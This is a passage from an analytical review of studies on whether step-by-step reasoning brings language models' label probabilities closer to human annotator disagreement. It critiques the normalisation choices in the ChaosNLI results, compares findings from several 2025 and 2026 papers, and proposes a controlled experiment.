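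Flat distributions would also explain why JSD fell even though accuracy dropped from 68.8% to 64.4%. If Qwen began by giving the labels nearly equal probabilities, its initial accuracy came from tiny differences between them. Reasoning may have made those differences larger. Average JSD would then fall as long as the differences favoured the majority label often enough. In that case, the lower JSD would reflect more decisive predictions rather than a better representation of human disagreement.

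The conversion may also exaggerate the influence of the choice of model. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change how a model answers, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But it does change the result of dividing by the sum, in the example from 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 to 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. Two models that behaved identically could therefore have different JSDs. The αNLI results give some reason to suspect this exaggeration. αNLI has only two labels, so once the text has determined which ranks first, only the size of the gap between them can still vary, yet the choice of model explained 76.9% of the variance in JSD.

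Chen and colleagues chose division because it "preserves the entropy of the original logits", their term for the raw scores. But raw scores aren't probabilities, so they have no entropy to preserve. The paper's appendix repeats one analysis with softmax, and the model still explains 77.1% of the variance in JSD on MNLI. However, that check used a temperature of 10, which also flattens the distribution, and it did not cover the comparison before and after reasoning. The ranking results are more reliable because neither conversion changes the order of the labels. On MNLI and SNLI, they support the claim that a borrowed chain determines the first choice but has much less influence on the order of the rest.

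### Why the two results can both be true

Ni and colleagues compared an instruction-tuned model with a reasoning model that had reasoned before answering, while Chen and colleagues compared a reasoning model with itself. The table shows the average distances on disputed items in Ni and colleagues' study, for prompts without worked examples, calculated from the study's published averages.

| | Answers directly | Reasons first |
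|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.260 | 0.211 |
| Reasoning models | not measured | 0.246 |

If the missing number were above 0.246, reasoning would help both kinds of model, but the reasoning models would still be further from people than the instruction-tuned models that reasoned. The apparent conflict would then be between the effect of a model's training and the effect of writing out reasoning.

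We can't use the ChaosNLI results to complete the table, because the studies differed in almost everything else too. One asked for the share of annotators who would choose a label, and used judgments of social media posts and chatbot answers, often with only four or five annotators per item. The other asked for the correct label, and used NLI items with 100 annotators each. The way of asking can matter more than the reasoning. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), models answered questions from a large American survey, and their JSD from people was 0.011 to 0.023 when they stated a distribution and 0.056 to 0.090 when they gave single answers. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines how often stated proportions and token probabilities disagree even about which answer is most likely.

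For predicting disagreement, the first study suggests trying step-by-step reasoning with an instruction-tuned model rather than assuming that a reasoning model will do better. Reasoning helped the instruction-tuned models in that study, so the results don't show that reasoning itself does harm. The second study supports the claim that models follow the conclusion of a reasoning text, even one from another model, but it doesn't show that reasoning brings a model's answer probabilities closer to the distribution of people's answers.

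### Evidence from newer models and other tasks

More recent studies have tested reasoning on related tasks, though none of those below repeats either design. Several found that reasoning narrows the answers or makes no difference. In *Beyond Averages* (2026), which had models replicate a consumer survey, prompting for explicit reasoning steadily worsened the match with people's answers. The paper suggests that writing out the reasoning commits the model to a single justification. Similarly, Qwen3-32B tended to find both readings of a Chinese phrase and then dismiss one. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or diversity between direct and step-by-step prompts, but the step-by-step answers were heavily concentrated on a few options.

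Hu and colleagues found that more reasoning before the answer also made little difference in SimBench. o4-mini's score rose from 27.77 to 28.99, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 40.80 to 39.46. They suspect that reasoning makes models too deliberate to predict people, who often answer by rules of thumb. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) tested one model 40 times on each of 18 dilemmas at every level of reasoning effort, and found that the level had no detectable effect on the model's choices.

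For the 2025 Learning with Disagreements task, *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) had a reasoning model predict several label distributions for each item, then selected the best. According to the paper's title, this method can't yet handle annotator disagreement either.

The reasoning chains may still contain information that the answers lack. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), people and recent reasoning models rated how likely inferences were. Gemini 3 tended to write longer chains for items on which people's ratings were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.50. Yet even the models' combined ratings were further from people's than two groups of people's ratings were from each other. Length is only a rough signal of spread, since a model may also write more about a difficult item that has one clear answer.

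*When Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a similar difference in models that answer questions about images. After Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had reasoned, the entropy of its answer token identified its mistakes no better than chance (0.492, where 0.5 is chance), while the entropy of its reasoning scored 0.647. For GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, the entropy of the answer token still scored 0.716. First-token probabilities after reasoning may therefore be informative for one model but not another.

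### An experiment that would separate the effects

An easy first step would be to recalculate the ChaosNLI results with ordinary softmax, since Chen and colleagues have published their scores and reasoning texts. If JSD still fell after reasoning, the improvement would not be a product of how the scores were converted to probabilities.

Separating the effects of training and reasoning would take a new experiment. Researchers could give two copies of one base model the same instruction tuning, then train only one further with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Both copies would label the same items directly and after reasoning, which would fill all four cells of the earlier table. If the extra training is harmful, the labels from the copy that received it should be further from people's labels, both with and without reasoning. If writing out reasoning is harmful, both copies should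 get worse when they reason. Reasoning might also hurt only the copy with the extra training, which would mean that the effect of reasoning depends on that training.

The items should include both clear and disputed sentences, so that a model can't do well by hedging, and each item should have about 100 annotators. For each item, researchers should sample about 100 reasoning chains, record the softmax probabilities after each, and average them to estimate P(y | x). They should also ask the model to state proportions, and give the same instructions about ambiguity in every condition. Repeating the test with the last sentence of each chain removed would show how much of the effect comes from a stated conclusion.

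Comparing an ambiguous sentence with a clarified version would show whether any narrowing of the spread is appropriate. After reasoning about "John and Anna are married to each other", a model should answer "contradiction" nearly every time. If its answers are just as consistent after reasoning about "John and Anna are married", the model has settled an ambiguity that the sentence leaves open.
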